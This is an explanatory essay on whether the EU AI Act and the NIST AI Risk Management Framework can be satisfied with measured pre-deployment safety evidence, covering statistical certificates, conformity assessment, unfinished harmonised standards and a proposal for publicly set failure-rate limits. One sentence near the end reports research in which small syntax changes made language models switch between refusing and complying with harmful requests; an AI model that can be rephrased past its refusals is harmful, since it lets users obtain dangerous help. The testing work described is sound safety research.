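# Whether the EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework Can Be Met with Measurable Safety Evidence Before Deployment

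## What the two texts require before deployment

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies and public bodies that sell or use AI systems in the EU. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework (RMF) in January 2023 as a guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Both texts call for evidence about a system's risks before it goes into use, but neither sets a numerical threshold that the evidence must meet.

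The Act is legally binding, and authorities can fine a company that breaks it and order its product off the market. The RMF is voluntary, so an organisation meets it by following it and being able to show that it has. Both texts define risk similarly, as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and a developer can try to estimate that probability by testing. How much such estimates help a developer meet either text depends on what a measured safety claim consists of and what each text requires of such a claim.

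### The parts of a measured safety claim

The maker of a program that sorts job applications might want to show that it seldom rejects applicants who meet the employer's stated criteria. Such a claim has four parts. The metric is the quantity the maker measures, here the share of qualified applications that the program wrongly rejects (the failure rate per input). The acceptance threshold is the highest failure rate at which the program passes, say 0.5%. The test domain (statisticians would call this the test population) is the set of inputs and conditions that the result covers, such as German-language applications for office jobs in 2026. The confidence level is how often the test method would give a true bound on the failure rate if the maker repeated the test many times.

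Suppose the maker draws 1,000 qualified applications at random from the test domain and the program gets every one right. This supports a failure rate below about 0.3% at 95% confidence, not a rate of zero, because a program that failed more often than 0.3% would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 random cases without an error. The program therefore passes a threshold of 0.5%. It would not pass a threshold of 0.1%, because 1,000 cases are too few to show that, even with no errors. A statistical certificate is a statement of this kind, that the failure rate in a test domain lies below a threshold at a given confidence level.

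Each part of the claim limits what can be concluded from it. The result does not cover Polish-language applications or nursing jobs, which are outside the test domain. The 95% describes the reliability of the method, not the probability that this particular program is safe. Estimating how many people would be affected also requires the number of applications. At a rate of 0.3%, a program that handles 10,000 qualified applications a month would wrongly reject 30 of them. For a machine that runs continuously, such as a braking system, engineers usually prefer a failure rate per hour of use, and converting between the two rates requires the number of inputs per hour.

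### Which systems carry the Act's strictest duties

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider. The Act, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's reference site, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer is anyone who uses the system under their own authority. In the example, the software company is a provider and the employer that buys the program is a deployer. An employer that builds such a program for its own recruitment is both.

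The EU AI Act's testing duties apply to high-risk AI systems, the class with the strictest rules short of a ban. The European Commission's text of *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk because of how it is used. *Annex III*, on the Future of Life Institute's site, lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The listed uses include filtering job applications, scoring creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, ranking emergency patients, and helping officials examine asylum claims. The credit-scoring entry expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

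A provider can exempt a system from the list under Article 6(3) if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider decides this itself, documents the decision before sale and registers the system. The exemption does not cover any system that profiles people, such as a program that scores job applicants. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things like a person's performance at work.

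An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, and that product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. This assessment checks that the product meets the law's requirements before it is sold. Section A of the Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* includes the laws on toys, recreational craft, medical devices and lifts.

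In July 2026 the EU narrowed this second route. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, a system used only for user assistance, efficiency, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, also shows machinery moving from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which already covered aviation and motor vehicles. Articles 9 to 15, which contain the testing duties, do not apply directly to high-risk systems under Section B, so any number an AI-controlled industrial robot must reach will have to come from machinery law. Even within Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where a product law already gives equal or better protection, so that particular duties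 of the AI Act can be limited.

Both routes depend heavily on the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* describes this as the purpose "as specified by the provider". The later tests are also based on the intended purpose, so a provider that specifies a narrow purpose can test the system in a narrow domain, although the Act also requires the provider to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

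### The testing duty and the standard for residual risk

Article 9 comes closer than any other part of the Act to setting a pass mark. The European Commission's *Article 9*, in its version of 27 July 2026, requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, add what it learns from post-market monitoring (the data it must collect on how the system performs in use), and take measures against the risks it finds. Paragraph 3 limits these duties to risks that better design or adequate technical information could reasonably reduce.

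Paragraph 5 requires that the residual risk after the provider has taken its measures "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. It does not specify who makes that judgement. The provider judges first, because it runs the risk management system. Where the law involves a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out conformity assessments, that body may judge again, and so may the national authorities that police products already on sale. Paragraph 5 gives none of them a numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

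The AI Act also contains a condition that a low failure rate alone does not satisfy. The provider has to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then control what it cannot eliminate, and then inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. Read literally, this condition means that a provider whose hiring program wrongly rejects 0.3% of qualified applicants, and which could cheaply bring that down to 0.1%, cannot stop at 0.3% merely because it had set its threshold at 0.5%. Determining whether the provider could have done better requires knowledge of the alternatives, which a passing result does not supply.

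The testing duty is in paragraphs 6 to 8. The provider must test the system to find suitable risk management measures and to ensure that it performs consistently and complies with the other high-risk requirements. Testing may take place at any point in development but must happen before the system reaches the market or enters service. The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose.

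"Prior defined" rules out running the test first and then declaring the score to be the target. "Metrics" and "thresholds" together rule out a purely verbal safety case, at least for whatever the tests cover. "Probabilistic" is less clear because the Act does not define it. It most naturally means a limit on how often the system may fail, such as in at most 0.5% of qualified applications. But an engineer might take it to mean the cut-off on a model's own probability score above which the program counts an applicant as suitable. A provider could fix that cut-off in advance without knowing how often the program errs. The purpose of the provision favours the first reading, since a test against a cut-off alone would not show consistent performance.

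Article 60 allows providers of Annex III systems and of Section A products to run tests in real-world conditions before sale, with a testing plan and safeguards. Since July 2026, a new Article 60a has allowed member states to set up similar schemes for Section B products. These tests are valuable for statistical claims because cases from real use are a more representative sample than invented ones.

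### Data, documents and declared accuracy

The value of a random sample of 1,000 cases depends on the pool from which the tester draws it. The European Commission's *Article 10* sets quality criteria for that pool. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors and as complete as possible in view of the intended purpose. They must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people on whom the deployer will use the system, and must reflect the geographical and behavioural setting of that use. For example, a provider that sells its hiring program in Portugal cannot rely on German applications to meet these criteria. If a system is not trained on data, as with a hand-written rule engine, the criteria still apply to its test set.

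The provider must examine its data for bias that could harm people's health, safety or rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. Comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires data on people's ethnicity, which data protection law generally forbids collecting. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus inserted in place of an older paragraph, makes an exception. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate, must restrict access to the sensitive data, and must delete it once the bias has been corrected. The exception makes it easier to measure differences in error rates, but the Act sets no limit on how large those differences may be.

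Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their life. Under paragraph 3, providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article's other requirements are even less specific. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and secure against attackers, including those who tamper with training data or craft inputs that make the model fail. Systems that keep learning after sale need protection against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and notes that earlier research paid them little attention. Another law now partly addresses the cybersecurity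 requirement. A high-risk system that satisfies the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

Article 15(2) directs the Commission to work with bodies that specialise in metrology, the science of measurement, to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. This implies that the measuring tools are unfinished. The article does not require the Commission to adopt any method.

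The declared figures have to be useful to the buyer. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to give the level of accuracy that the provider tested the system against and that the deployer can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also give performance for specific groups. An employer reading the instructions for the hiring program should therefore learn both the failure rate and the conditions under which that rate stops being reliable. The instructions also describe the automatic logs that Article 12 requires and the means of human oversight that Article 14 requires, both of which the provider must build in. Neither is a test result, though the provider would later use the logs to check whether the tested rate has held up.

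For inspectors there is a longer file. Article 11 obliges the provider to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists its contents. They include:

- the validation and testing procedures, with the data used and its main characteristics;
- the metrics for accuracy, robustness, compliance with the other requirements and potentially discriminatory impacts;
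- test logs, and test reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed;
- the expected overall accuracy, and the accuracy for specific persons or groups;
- a description of why the chosen performance metrics are appropriate for this system.

The last item is the clearest sign that providers choose the metrics, since they would not need to defend metrics the law had prescribed. Small and medium-sized companies may supply all this on a simplified form, which notified bodies have to accept. The Digital Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. The documentation must still show that the system complies.

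In addition to the file, the European Commission's *Article 17* requires a quality management system with written policies that cover, among other things, which tests the provider runs before, during and after development, and how often. A smaller company may put in proportionately less effort, but it must provide the same level of protection.

These articles require three of the four parts of a measured claim. The provider must name a metric, set a threshold before testing and justify its test data, but it chooses the value in each case, provided the choice is "appropriate". No provision requires the fourth part, a confidence level, or any minimum number of test cases. Two providers could both declare a failure rate of zero, one after 50 cases and the other after 50,000, and both would have given the metric and the level that Article 15(3) requires. Anyone with access to the signed test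 reports could see the difference, but it might not appear in the instructions for use. Although the text doesn't say so, a strict reader could plausibly argue that a "probabilistic" threshold needs some account of uncertainty, or that data with "appropriate statistical properties" must include enough cases to support the claim.

### Who checks the evidence

For most uses on the Annex III list, nobody outside the company examines any of this before sale. The procedure in Annex VI, which the Act calls internal control, has only three steps. First, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. Next, it examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that its design process and post-market monitoring plan match the documentation.

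Annex VII of the EU AI Act sets out the procedure for assessment by a notified body. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and may not lodge the same application with another. The notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can get full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant. It can demand further evidence or tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable means of verification have failed.

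If the system conforms, the notified body issues a certificate with its conclusions and any conditions. If the system does not conform, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. Where the fault lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may run more tests. These powers could support serious statistical testing, but Annex VII sets no threshold, so the notified body still tests against the provider's number or its own professional opinion of that number.

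The European Commission's *Article 43* lets providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, choose between the two procedures only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law) or common specifications, the Commission's own substitute for them. If suitable standards or specifications do not exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must go to a notified body. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. Providers in the other seven areas of Annex III assess themselves, whether or not they follow any standard.

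Products under Section A of Annex I go through the assessment procedure in their own product law, with the AI requirements added. The Digital Omnibus extended this assessment to the quality management system. Some product laws let manufacturers do without a third party if they apply harmonised standards. The Omnibus kept that option, but manufacturers may use it for a high-risk AI system only if the standards or common specifications they apply also cover all the AI requirements.

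| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, harmonised standards applied in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, standards absent or applied in part | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| The other seven areas of Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, Section A | As the product's own law provides, usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
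| Products under Annex I, Section B | As the product's own law provides | Articles 9 to 15 do not apply directly |

The maker of the hiring program thus selects the metric, sets the threshold, collects the test data, runs the test, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and checks its own file. The evidence still has value, because the file is signed, authorities can ask for it, and a provider that expects to defend its choices later has a reason to make them carefully. But the Act's most demanding scrutiny of test results applies to a minority of systems, even though a wrongful rejection by a hiring program or a welfare eligibility system is as real a harm as a false match by a face recognition system. The Commission can move the other seven areas, in whole or in part, to assessment by notified bodies, and must consider how well internal control is working and whether there are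 enough notified bodies to do the work.

A substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider planned them and documented them, along with their effect on performance, at the first assessment.

### When the duties start

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its recitals list late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment among the reasons why compliance had proved a heavier burden than expected.

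According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's site, the rules apply to a system already on the market when the duties begin only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exception is systems intended for use by public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring program released in early 2027, and without significant design changes, its provider would never have to produce the test evidence that Article 9 requires for a newer competing program.

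### The NIST framework

NIST wrote the RMF for organisations of any size and sector to use in whole or in part. It defines no high-risk class and no legal role of provider, and no authority enforces it. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, an article on controls before deployment, contrasts the EU's bans on certain biometric surveillance with the US reliance on voluntary guidelines of this sort.

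Version 1.0 of the framework (NIST AI 100-1) groups the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the culture of the organisation, and applies across the other three. Under Map, the organisation works out the system's purpose and setting, who could be affected and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it analyses and tracks those risks using quantitative or qualitative methods, or both. Under Manage, it decides what to do about them and commits resources. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, and each subcategory briefly describes an outcome the organisation should reach.

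A few RMF subcategories directly concern evidence before deployment. Under MAP 1.5, the organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it is ready to bear. Under MEASURE 2.5, it demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development. MEASURE 2.6 is the closest the framework comes to a safety test. Under it, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe, that the residual negative risk does not exceed its risk tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly when operating beyond the limits of its knowledge. Under MANAGE 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether development or deployment should go ahead.

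Followed in order, these steps make a complete decision procedure, except that the organisation must set its own risk tolerance. The hiring software company could write down a tolerance of 0.5% wrongful rejections under MAP 1.5, test 1,000 random applications, find the rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence, record under MEASURE 2.5 that the result holds only for office jobs in Germany, and approve the release under MANAGE 1.1. A company that wrote down 5% could follow the same steps just as faithfully. NIST states that the framework can help an organisation prioritise risks but does not prescribe risk tolerance. It does advise organisations to halt development and deployment where a system presents unacceptable risks, such as imminent and significant harm, until they can manage them. Each organisation still defines what is unacceptable, within the laws and sector rules that bind it.

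The company could also follow the RMF with far fewer numbers. MEASURE 2.3 allows qualitative as well as quantitative measures of performance, provided they are demonstrated in conditions similar to those of deployment. Under MEASURE 1.1, the organisation documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure. This is useful because a reader of an honest RMF file can see which risks were not measured. The Act has no direct equivalent, and a provider must show that the whole residual risk is acceptable, including any part for which it has no good metric.

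NIST has intended from the start to revise the RMF, and planned a formal review with outside input by 2028 at the latest. In July 2024 it added a companion profile for generative AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The plan did not ask NIST to add a numerical risk tolerance.

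## Why neither text sets a numerical pass mark

The EU writes its product laws in broad terms and leaves the detail to technical standards, most of which are unfinished. NIST has no power to impose a limit on anyone. Both texts also cover so many uses of AI that no single failure rate would suit them all.

### How EU product law leaves the detail to standards

The AI Act belongs to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common system for product safety law, which is based on a method dating from 1985. Since then, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, EU product laws have contained only "essential requirements", and harmonised standards have supplied the technical detail. The wording of Article 15, which requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", is typical of such laws.

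The Commission first sends a request to one or more of the recognised European standards organisations. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, private bodies whose members are the national standards institutes. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and the national members comment and vote. The Commission then checks each finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it has met the duties the standard covers. Providers may instead comply in some other way. The European Parliament and the member states can object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

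It makes sense to leave numerical pass marks out of legislation because people who build and test a product know better than legislators what it can currently achieve, and a committee can revise a standard without amending the law. If the Act itself had capped wrongful rejections by hiring programs at 0.5% in 2024, changing the figure would have required a new law.

The method can also produce exact pass marks. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) gives the example of the Commission's common specification for medical tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. The specification sets out how many experiments the manufacturer must run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, which metrics to record and which thresholds the test must exceed. The manufacturer therefore knows before it starts how much evidence will be enough. So the lack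 of a number in the AI Act is normal for an EU product law, but the lack of one in the standards still needs explaining.

### Why the method strains with AI

JTC 21 is writing standards for hiring programs, credit scoring, emergency triage and border control. A failure rate that is tolerable when a program sorts job applications could be far too high when it ranks emergency patients, so a standard for every sector can hardly contain a single limit. A limit is easier to set for an HIV test, because the test has one purpose and a laboratory can usually establish the right answer.

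Machine learning also makes verification harder. Engineers can break conventional software into components, check each one separately and then verify the whole. Pouget and Zuhdi observe that most machine-learning systems do not allow this, so developers have to rely on intensive testing, which makes it hard to anticipate how a system will behave in new situations. IEC 61508, the established standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, assigns one of four "safety integrity levels" according to how dangerous a failure would be, and the level determines the performance the system needs. But the standard recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems, because engineers cannot verify an AI system's components closely enough. When the Commission's Joint Research Centre assessed eight promising AI standards, it rated the maturity and detail of all of them as middling or poor.

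Product standards have rarely had to deal with fundamental rights. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the standard-setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, and the digital rights network EDRi agreed that such decisions belong in the democratic process. This is a strong reason for engineers not to decide how much discrimination is acceptable, but a weaker one for leaving out limits on physical failures, which standards committees routinely set in other fields.

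The legislators have left the number to the standards, but the standard-setters do not want to choose it where rights are at stake. Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the European Commission could work with civil society to set the thresholds for rights itself, using common specifications. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

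### Where the standards stand in December 2026

JTC 21 has finished one of the main standards for high-risk AI systems. The others are drafts, which carry the prefix "prEN".

| Standard | Subject | Article of the Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft; German consultation ended in November 2026 |
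| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness, or transparency (catalogues differ) | 15 or 13 | Draft; German edition due in January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15 | Project began in August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft; consultation began in May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Draft |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | 10 | Draft |

The draft of EN 18286 failed to win the required approval in its first consultation, which closed in January 2026. It fell short both by number of national members and by weighted population, and it drew 1,288 comments, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the committee. A revised version passed. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect, through Commission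 Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, to 14 October.

EN 18286 concerns the provider's organisation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* ties the standard to Article 17, which requires providers to run a quality management system. The consultation draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), explains "quality" as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. Its clauses cover procedures such as assigning responsibilities, ensuring staff competence, managing data, verification, changing the system and reporting incidents. None of its headings mentions a level of accuracy or safety that the AI system must reach, and the clause titled "Performance evaluation" covers review, improvement and the planning of changes. This fits Article 17, which requires written procedures but no particular test result. A company whose hiring program wrongly rejected one qualified applicant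 in ten could have an exemplary quality management system. It would still have to justify that failure rate under Articles 9 and 15, where EN 18286 gives it no presumption of conformity.

The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), bears more directly on the pass mark because it addresses the "acceptable" residual risk of Article 9. According to its scope clause, the draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for risk acceptability "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Under the draft, the provider adopts a policy for setting its criteria, then sets them for the residual risks and for the overall residual risk. The provider identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and compares the results with the criteria. It must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. The draft also has clauses on test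 plans, testing in real-world conditions and test reports, and annexes on criteria for interference with fundamental rights and on the objective evidence that can support a criterion.

For the hiring program, this means the software company would still set the 0.5% figure itself, but it would need a reasoned policy and evidence to support it. That is better than a bare number and close to what the RMF recommends, except that here the procedure would help to satisfy a binding law.

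The Commission may not find this precise enough. Its checklist for reviewing standards calls for requirements clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and for reproducible tests that demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. In February 2025, about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the existing drafts and found that one of the main problems was the level of detail in the technical requirements. JTC 21 can answer that a procedure is verifiable too, because an assessor can check whether the company had criteria, whether evidence supported them and whether the program met them. But two assessors could agree on all of that and still disagree about whether 0.5% is acceptable.

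Work on accuracy is further behind, and standards catalogues differ on its structure. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards institute DIN, gives prEN 18229-2 the title "Accuracy and robustness" but an abstract about transparency. The entry of the same name from StandICT.eu, a project that supports European experts in standard-setting, calls the draft "Transparency". DIN also lists a new project, "Part 4: Accuracy", which began on 4 August 2026. The committee has most likely moved accuracy into its own part. According to StandICT.eu's entry, Part 4 will cover terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and is "not specific to any particular sector". A document of that kind can regulate how providers choose, calculate and report a metric, but it is unlikely to set the score a hiring program needs.

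The cybersecurity draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), also sets no numerical limits. It describes organisational and technical measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" for high-risk systems throughout their life. The drafts on bias and data are meant to support Article 10 of the AI Act, which has no numerical limits either.

It is unclear whether the Commission's work with metrology bodies under Article 15(2) has produced any finished benchmarks. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, refers providers to prEN 18229-2 in its guide to accuracy and offers its own non-binding advice until the standards are available. With a benchmark such as a common set of test job applications, an employer could compare two hiring programs on equal terms, but someone would still have to decide what score was good enough.

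### How late standards delayed the law

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final. They were due by August 2025, but in April of that year CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, attributes the delay to a timetable that was tight from the start, the need for consensus among JTC 21's unusually large and varied membership, and the Commission's request for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. Smith's later post, *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes heated disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance.

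JTC 21 could not simply adopt an international standard either. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, dates from 2023, but the European Commission judged it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall objective were fundamentally different. The risk management draft suggests where the difference lies when it states that it is not intended for managing risks faced by organisations. The Act is concerned with risks to other people, such as job applicants rejected by a hiring program.

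ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that by late 2025 the Commission had proposed delaying the high-risk rules until standards and other support tools were in place. The Digital Omnibus that became law in July 2026 instead postponed the rules to fixed dates. For the uses in Annex III, they will apply from December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only gained time. She objects to the Act from industry's side, as overregulation that demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who wanted stricter rules could make the same complaint, because the Omnibus left "appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" risk as open as before. But the standards did need more time, among other things. EN 18286 went from a failed consultation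 to the Official Journal in less than nine months. The German consultation on the draft risk management standard ended on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). At the same pace, the Commission could cite that standard around August 2027, four months before the duties begin.

An accuracy standard is less likely to be ready in time. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* dates the approval of the EN 18286 project to October 2024, and the standard was cited two years later. An accuracy standard begun in August 2026 that took as long would be cited in August 2028, eight months too late for the maker of the hiring program. JTC 21 may move faster, since it can reuse earlier drafts on accuracy and robustness, and the Commission has said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps. But providers should probably prepare to defend their own accuracy thresholds without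 a cited standard.

Product makers may wait even longer for standards that fit their sector. In a recital to the Omnibus, the European Union calls on the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law. So far this is only a request. The new standards are to build on the existing work for the AI Act and for the product law concerned. If European standards ever contain numerical limits for AI, this is a likely place for them, because a committee that deals with one type of product can agree on a purpose, a test domain and a tolerable failure rate.

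### Who writes the standards

Any threshold in a harmonised standard would come from a private committee and gain legal effect when the Commission cited it. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the public could not find out whom the experts represented.

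The two sides disagreed about the Commission's responsibility. The European Commission (2025) had told the group that it was not responsible for the content CEN and CENELEC produce or for how they produce it. The Ombudsman asked how this was consistent with the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring of standard-setting. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and assessing the final drafts, but maintained that the standards organisations were responsible for the technical content. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21.

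The Commission also said that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It cited a survey within the committee in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey is some evidence against the charge of industry dominance, but the "independents" may include consultants with industry clients, and the complainants had specifically asked for consultants to disclose their clients.

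In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them. She nevertheless encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions, which her office publicised two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions do not oblige CEN or CENELEC to publish anything, but more openness would make any numerical limit on wrongful rejections easier to defend to rejected applicants, because they could see who had argued for it and why.

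### Why NIST leaves the tolerance to each organisation

The NIST RMF covers the same variety of uses as the AI Act, but NIST lacks the EU's legal mechanisms. The RMF describes risk tolerance as highly contextual and specific to the application and the use. Banks and hospitals already have their own regulators and legal duties, which a general pass mark from NIST could not replace or override.

This explains why there is no universal number, but not why the RMF offers so little help in choosing one. Pouget and Zuhdi criticise both the RMF and the international risk management standards for requiring organisations to determine their criteria for acceptable risk while giving no meaningful guidance on how to do it. NIST could have published worked examples for particular sectors without making them compulsory.

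The RMF also acknowledged in 2023 that experts had not agreed on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk. NIST's recent work mostly addresses that problem, including through evaluation guides in its AI 800 series. AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. AI 800-3, from February 2026, uses statistical models to separate a system's score on a fixed set of questions from its expected score on the wider population of similar questions. For the hiring program, these are its error rates on the 1,000 applications in the test and on all the applications in the test domain. Reporting the second figure with its uncertainty gives much stronger evidence under MEASURE 2.5, the RMF's outcome on validity and reliability, than reporting only the first.

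In July 2026 NIST added a testing service, the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the data from developers would prevent them from training their models on the answers, a common problem with public benchmarks. The grades could let buyers compare models without relying on the sellers' own tests. But they will cover only the selected areas, and an employer would still need to test the hiring program on applications like those it receives and decide how many wrongful rejections to accept.

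## The case for certifying a maximum failure rate

Both texts leave the acceptance threshold to whoever builds or uses the system, and the standards committees have so far declined to choose one. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority choose it instead. The authority would publish a maximum failure rate for a type of system before any testing, and a statistical test would then show whether a particular system stays below that rate. The proposal is modeled on aviation, where regulators set numerical limits for dangerous failures.

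### A public limit, then a test

In the first stage, the authority fixes the acceptance threshold and the test domain, which Levy and Perl write as δ (delta) and ε (epsilon). They describe the domain as the variations in formatting, phrasing or sensor noise that the system will meet in use and must handle consistently. An authority might allow the hiring program to wrongly reject 0.5% of qualified applications, and list variations such as different CV layouts, spelling mistakes and synonyms for job titles.

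Levy and Perl argue that engineering alone cannot determine the threshold. They compare it to setting a speed limit, where a society accepts the accidents that come with a given speed because people also want to travel. They want regulators and developers to define the domain together because it is partly a technical matter.

A domain also has to specify how often each kind of case occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report from a Berlin company, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and whose developer has promised 90% accuracy. The program passes with 94% if the test uses 900 cats and 100 dogs, but fails with 86% if those numbers are swapped. Its accuracy is 90.7% when cats and dogs appear in roughly the same proportions as in Germany. Levy and Perl say less about this mix than about variations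 around each input, though they want results for different categories weighted by how often each occurs in use.

In the second stage, a tester calculates an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes only if the bound is no higher than δ. Levy and Perl use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. Neither requires access to the model's internals, so an outside assessor could test a proprietary system. However, both require the model's confidence score for each possible answer, which the supplier would have to provide.

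### The reasons for a public limit

Much of the argument depends on the test being repeatable. Anyone with access to the system could repeat it with the same threshold and domain, and Levy and Perl write that the result "either confirms or defeats the original certificate". A description of procedures can't be checked this way. Ordinary benchmark scores are repeatable too, but they can depend heavily on wording. Levy and Perl cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes in syntax made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20%.

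One failed retest would prove less than Levy and Perl suggest. Suppose the authority allows 0.5% wrongful rejections and requires 95% confidence. On 1,000 random applications, the hiring program passes if it makes at most one error. A program whose true failure rate is 0.1%, well within the limit, would still fail about one test in four. A failed retest is therefore a reason to test more, and only a larger sample or repeated failures would show that the certificate was wrong.

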